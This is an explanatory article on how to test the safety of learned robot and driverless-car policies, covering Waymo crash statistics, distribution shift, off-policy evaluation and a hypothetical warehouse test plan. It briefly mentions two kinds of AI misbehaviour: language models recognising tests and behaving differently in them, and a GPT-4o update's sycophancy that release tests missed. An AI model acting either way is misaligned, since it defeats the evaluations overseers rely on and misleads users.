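Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to RAND's 275 million. The company considers this too little for a finding about deaths and does not report them separately. The standard may also need to be stricter, because newer cars are much safer than the average car on the road, as the safety engineer Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. If a fair benchmark had half the death rate, the required distance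 without a death would double to about 550 million miles.

More common harms give clearer results. Waymo's cars were in 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could produce a count of 3 even if the true average were as high as about 9, but 9 would still be about 85% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had.

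These are the company's own figures, but they rest on crash reports that it must file with the government and that outsiders can check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, separately analyzed 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, close to Waymo's current figure of 82%. The reduction was 68% for all crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police.

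The same study shows how much results can vary between cities. The cars' rate of these crashes was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the cars had driven few miles there. Anyone who had tested the cars only in Phoenix would have overestimated their advantage over human drivers in San Francisco.

When a fleet enters a new city, frequent events give the earliest evidence of whether its safety record still holds. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June, and by the end of that month its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a crash that caused a serious injury. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, but an equally dangerous fleet would still have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo's cars had about 7 crashes that caused any injury, compared with 56 expected for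 human drivers, a difference that chance cannot explain.

### Why the guarantee lapses

A confidence bound describes the average over the conditions of the test. Suppose a policy picks up boxes 99% of the time and soft bags 60% of the time. In a test with 95% boxes and 5% bags, it succeeds in about 97% of trials. If a new customer orders 30% bags, success falls to about 87% even though the policy has not changed. Running ten times as many trials with the original mix would have measured the 97% more precisely, but it would not have measured the success rate on the new customer's orders.

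Conditions that the test left out are worse, because the developer has no success rate for them. Suppose a policy has shown 99.9% success under test conditions, but 5% of its work takes place under new ones. The policy could fail every time under the new conditions, so the test guarantees an overall success rate of only $0.95\times0.999$, or about 95%.

Language models add a further difficulty, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

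The policy's own actions can also change the conditions, which undermines *conformal prediction*, a popular way to put a safety margin around a learned model's predictions. Suppose a robot predicts where a worker's hand will be half a second from now. Its developers compare 100 past predictions with what happened and find that 95 were within 8 centimetres. If the robot keeps 8 centimetres clear of the predicted position, the hand should stay within that margin about 95% of the time, whichever prediction model the robot uses.

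The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their statistics. But with a margin of only 8 centimetres, the robot comes closer than before, and the worker may flinch or reach around it. Yu (2026) explains in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* that the loop between robot and person inherently breaks exchangeability, because each robot action influences the person's next movement. People also get used to the robot, so a policy trained on their earlier behaviour and a margin computed from it can go out of date within the same session.

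Even without this feedback, a 95% guarantee for one prediction is weak over a whole task. If each prediction may fail 5% of the time and we don't know how failures cluster, the guaranteed probability that 20 predictions in a row all succeed is $1-20\times0.05=0$.

Yu's survey discusses several fixes. The robot can widen its margin whenever the hand has moved outside it too often, which keeps the long-run failure rate near 5%, but failures can bunch together. Developers can also collect the 100 cases while the robot varies its movements at random, so that the data cover people's responses to different actions. The random movements must be safe around people, which limits how much the robot can vary them.

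Learning from many people at once creates a related problem. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the statistics of systems that learn while they interact with people. One of its examples is HeartSteps, a phone app that uses reinforcement learning to decide when to suggest a walk. If such an app pools its users' data and the first users ignore its evening suggestions, it may stop sending them to anyone. The records of 1,000 users are then not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, because each user's treatment depended on other users' data. Ordinary statistical methods are generally invalid for such data and can make the results look more certain than they are. A robot fleet that shares one policy while it learns has the same problem.

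Repeating the training may not produce the same policy. Gazi and colleagues describe a case in which a standard algorithm used too simple a model of the reward and, across repeated runs in the same environment, settled on different choices for the same situation. When this happens, a good result from one deployment is weak evidence about the next, even if conditions haven't changed.

Conditions usually change between one use of a system and the next. The developers of HeartSteps first used it with inactive adults in the American Midwest, then with people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and later with people with obesity in the Southwest. Gazi and colleagues treat such changes as a normal part of using reinforcement learning with people. They recommend a repeating cycle in which the system learns during use, then people analyse the results and revise it before it is used again.

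### Judging a policy from old records

Since new trials are expensive, developers would like to test a policy on records of what people or earlier policies did. Gazi and colleagues call this *off-policy evaluation*. A common method counts each recorded outcome more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to take the recorded action:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{b(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

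Here $s_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ are the recorded state, action and outcome in case $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy, and $b$ is the probability that the people in the records chose that action. The method works if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

Medical records often omit information that doctors used to choose a treatment. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients with either a strong drug or a standard one, and half of the patients were severely ill. The strong drug raises survival from 50% to 70% among the severely ill and from 90% to 95% among the rest. Doctors gave it to 90% of the severely ill, but to only 10% of the others because of its side effects. They judged severity at the bedside and did not write it down.

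| Treatment | Severely ill patients | Other patients | Survival in the records | Survival if everyone got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drug | 450 | 50 | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Standard drug | 50 | 450 | 86.0% | 70.0% |

A developer who uses these records to evaluate the policy "always give the strong drug" will estimate a survival rate of 72.5% and choose the standard drug instead. That choice would lead to about 125 more deaths per 1,000 patients. With a million records, the developer would reach the same wrong conclusion more confidently.

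If the doctors had recorded severity, the formula would give the right answer of 82.5%. But each of the 50 less ill patients who received the strong drug would count ten times, so a few unusual cases could distort the result. If doctors had never given less ill patients the strong drug, the records would contain no evidence about its effect on them. Gazi and colleagues describe methods that combine the weights with a model of the outcomes, and others that use additional data to correct for unrecorded influences. These methods also depend on assumptions that the records can rarely confirm.

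The logs of a supervised robot can be misleading in the same way. Operators take over when an attempt is going badly, so attempts with human control may fail more often than those without it, even if every takeover helped. Someone who reads this as evidence against human help might remove operators from the cases that need them. Old records can help find weak policies with little effort and choose what to test, but deciding to rely on a policy requires trials in which that policy acts.

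### Policies that change while in service

The results of new trials apply only to the version tested, which is awkward for systems that learn during use. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, present one such system, TIDE, which updates a large pretrained robot policy while the robot works and an operator stands by to correct it. TIDE learns by imitation, without a reward or critic. It divides each recording into stretches of 50 actions and labels each stretch by whether the person or the policy performed it. The policy learns from both kinds, and in use the system always runs it in "human" mode.

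After every five successful episodes, the robot receives a new version of the policy. When inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, it completed 41 successful episodes in 21.6 minutes of movement, with a person in control for 3.7% of the time. The policy therefore changed eight times in a session of less than an hour.

Five successes in five trials would show only that the success rate is above 55%. The five episodes don't show even that, because TIDE discards failed episodes and counts those that succeeded with the operator's help. Testing all eight versions to the 99.9% standard would take 23,960 trials in total, or about 210 hours of movement.

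Gu and colleagues tested only the final TIDE policy, 20 times per task and without help. It did better than a policy trained on the same amount of additional demonstrations. It did about as well as a policy that stayed fixed while corrections were collected and was updated only afterwards. The two tied on the screwdriver bit, and TIDE completed one more attempt out of 20 on each of two towel tasks and two more on packing a chain. Twenty trials per task cannot rule out a moderate difference, but so far there is little evidence that a robot must change its policy during work to learn well. A company can collect corrections with a tested version, train the next version separately, and put it into service once it has passed its own test.

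If a system has to keep learning in use, developers can test the learning process instead of each version. Clinical trials of adaptive treatments do something similar. According to Gazi and colleagues, researchers often have to specify the learning algorithm and its settings in advance, and changing them during the trial can invalidate the results. For a system like TIDE, each trial would consist of a whole session and a test of the resulting policy. If 59 independent sessions all ended with an acceptable policy, then probably at least 95% of sessions under the same conditions would too. Gu and colleagues have not measured how much results vary between sessions, or whether the policy keeps its older skills.

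### Testing the person as well

While an operator supervises the robot, its safety depends on both of them. If the robot is about to cause damage in a share $f$ of its attempts, and the operator prevents this with probability $c$, damage occurs at the rate

$$f\,(1-c)$$

Suppose the robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 attempts and the operator catches 90% of them. Damage occurs once in 10,000 attempts. An update halves the robot's mistakes to one in 2,000, but the operator starts to trust it and catches only 70% of them. Damage now occurs once in about 6,700 attempts. A test of the robot alone would show an improvement, although the robot and operator together have become more dangerous.

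Some cars steer themselves but require a driver to stay alert. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising such a car can wear down the driver's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The record of driverless taxis is therefore weak evidence about the safety of these partly automated cars, which depends on a person taking over in time.

Robot operators are inconsistent even when they are paying attention. In the video test by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, one operator's timing sometimes varied by more than 3.3 seconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels more than 80 centimetres in that time. The humanoid experiment by Zhu and colleagues showed that late takeovers also harm the next version of the policy.

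The operators in the video test knew that each recording would show a failure, but an operator in a warehouse may wait all day for one. A robot that takes 30 seconds per attempt and makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 attempts makes one about every eight hours. To show that operators catch 95% of such mistakes, a company would have to observe them catching 59 in a row, which would take about 59 shifts if each operator watched one robot.

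The company can stage mistakes to get results sooner, but frequent staged mistakes keep operators alert, so the test overstates how well they catch real ones. It should stage mistakes about as rarely as real ones occur and spread the shifts over many operators. Testing a single operator, as many of the studies in the previous section did, would measure only that person's vigilance.

It is not clear how many operators are enough. Yu proposes a study that keeps the algorithm fixed, varies the number and diversity of the people it learns from, and plots how well it then works with new people. Until someone does this with robot operators, researchers will have to choose the number by judgement. Yu also suggests that every paper report the minutes of human time and the number of participants alongside the number of robot trials, which would at least show readers how narrow the evidence is.

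### A test plan for a warehouse robot

A hypothetical company wants to use 100 robot arms in ten warehouses. Each arm picks items from bins and packs them into boxes. A remote operator supervises several arms and takes over when one is in trouble. The company trained the policy with human corrections in one warehouse. The numbers below are illustrative, but the calculations would be the same for other robots.

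The company first writes down the claims it wants to show are true. Without help, an arm should damage an item or drop one outside its work area in fewer than one in 1,000 picks, and it should pack at least 95% of items correctly. Operators should catch at least 95% of dangerous mistakes in time. The company also lists the conditions these claims cover, such as the kinds and proportions of items in a year's orders, the range of lighting, and the busiest season. Any condition outside the list needs a new test or a person to do the work.

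The main test uses six arms, two in each of three warehouses, and none of these arms or warehouses supplied training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used a smaller version of this safeguard, with 120 trials per task on two robots kept out of training. In the main test, each arm makes 1,050 picks, for a total of 6,300, with items in the same proportions as in real orders. The system passes if the six arms together cause damage at most twice, which would show with 95% confidence that the damage rate is below one in 1,000 picks.

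The company could instead require 2,995 picks without any damage, but a good arm would often fail that test by bad luck. An arm that causes damage once in 5,000 picks would pass it only 55% of the time, compared with about 87% for the longer test. The company sets these numbers before the first pick. It may stop the test as soon as damage occurs a third time, because the arm has then failed, but it may not add picks afterwards to turn a failure into a pass.

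Staff then deliberately change the conditions. They dim the lights, shift a camera, fit a worn gripper, overfill the bins, and introduce new packaging and transparent bags. Testing eight single changes and four pairs of changes, with 100 picks for each, takes 1,200 picks. This measures the success rate in each case to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to find a serious weakness. If success falls sharply when a camera shifts, the company can secure the camera or retrain the policy, and then repeat the main test.

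The arms then start work on real orders in one warehouse, where the company tests the operators. It picks 20 at random from staff lists that include new employees and the night shift. Each works three ordinary shifts and supervises the usual number of arms. Once per shift, at an unannounced time, a program makes an arm begin a harmless imitation of a dangerous mistake. A second person watches throughout and can stop the arms. If the operators catch all 60 staged mistakes in time, the company can conclude that operators catch more than 95% of such mistakes, provided that the misses would not all come from a few people. If they miss one, it can conclude only that operators catch more than about 92%.

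If both parts of the system pass, the company extends the service to three warehouses and later to all ten. At each stage it tracks damage, unaided success and takeovers for each warehouse and kind of item, and people inspect a random sample of the picks that the arms logged as successful. Because staff look at these figures every day, the alarm should use a betting test like the one described above. The company decides beforehand how strong the evidence must be for it to return the arms to the previous version. Operators also need a way to report anything odd, since OpenAI's release tests missed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update because none of them measured it.

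Monitoring can also reveal harms too rare to show up in the main test. If 100 arms each make 120 picks an hour for 16 hours a day, they make 3 million picks in about 16 days. If no one is injured in that time, the injury rate would be below about one in a million picks. But people face the risk while this evidence is being collected, so until then the company should limit the arms' speed and force enough that a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone.

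The main test and the tests with deliberate changes need repeating after every update to the policy or change to the equipment around it. Equipment changes matter because, as *Physical AI* notes, even a different control rate alters the system under test. The operators' test needs repeating when an update changes how the arms fail or how often they need help.

The time and labor estimates below assume 30 seconds per pick, one person beside each arm to restock bins and check results, and an hour to set up each deliberate change.

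| Part | Trials | Robot hours | Extra staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 6,300 picks | 53 | 53 |
| Deliberate changes | 1,200 picks | 10 | 22 |
| Operators | 60 staged mistakes in 60 eight-hour shifts | None beyond normal work | 480 for the second person |
| Total before wider release | 7,500 picks and 60 staged mistakes | 63 | 555 |
| Each later update | 7,500 picks | 63 | 75 |

At $40 an hour, the first round costs about $22,000 in wages and each update about $3,000. Six arms working in parallel can finish the picks for an update in about ten and a half hours, plus set-up time.

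Many developers would object that this testing takes too long. HIL-SERL learns most tasks in an hour or two, so the test takes far longer than the training, and a company that improves its policy every day could not repeat the test after each change. If the robot would spare workers injuries, delaying its use also means more injuries. Waymo makes a similar argument about cars and cites later modelling by RAND, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

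The cost is modest for a fleet because the company tests each version of the policy, not every arm. For a fleet of 100 arms, the first round costs about $220 per arm. Daily updates would be unaffordable, but the company can collect corrections every day and release a new version once a month for about $36,000 a year. A workshop with a single arm that packs cheap, soft goods can accept a test of 299 picks without damage, which takes two and a half hours and shows a damage rate below 1%. The argument for early release applies only if the robot is already somewhat safer than the people it replaces, and the company needs a test to know that.
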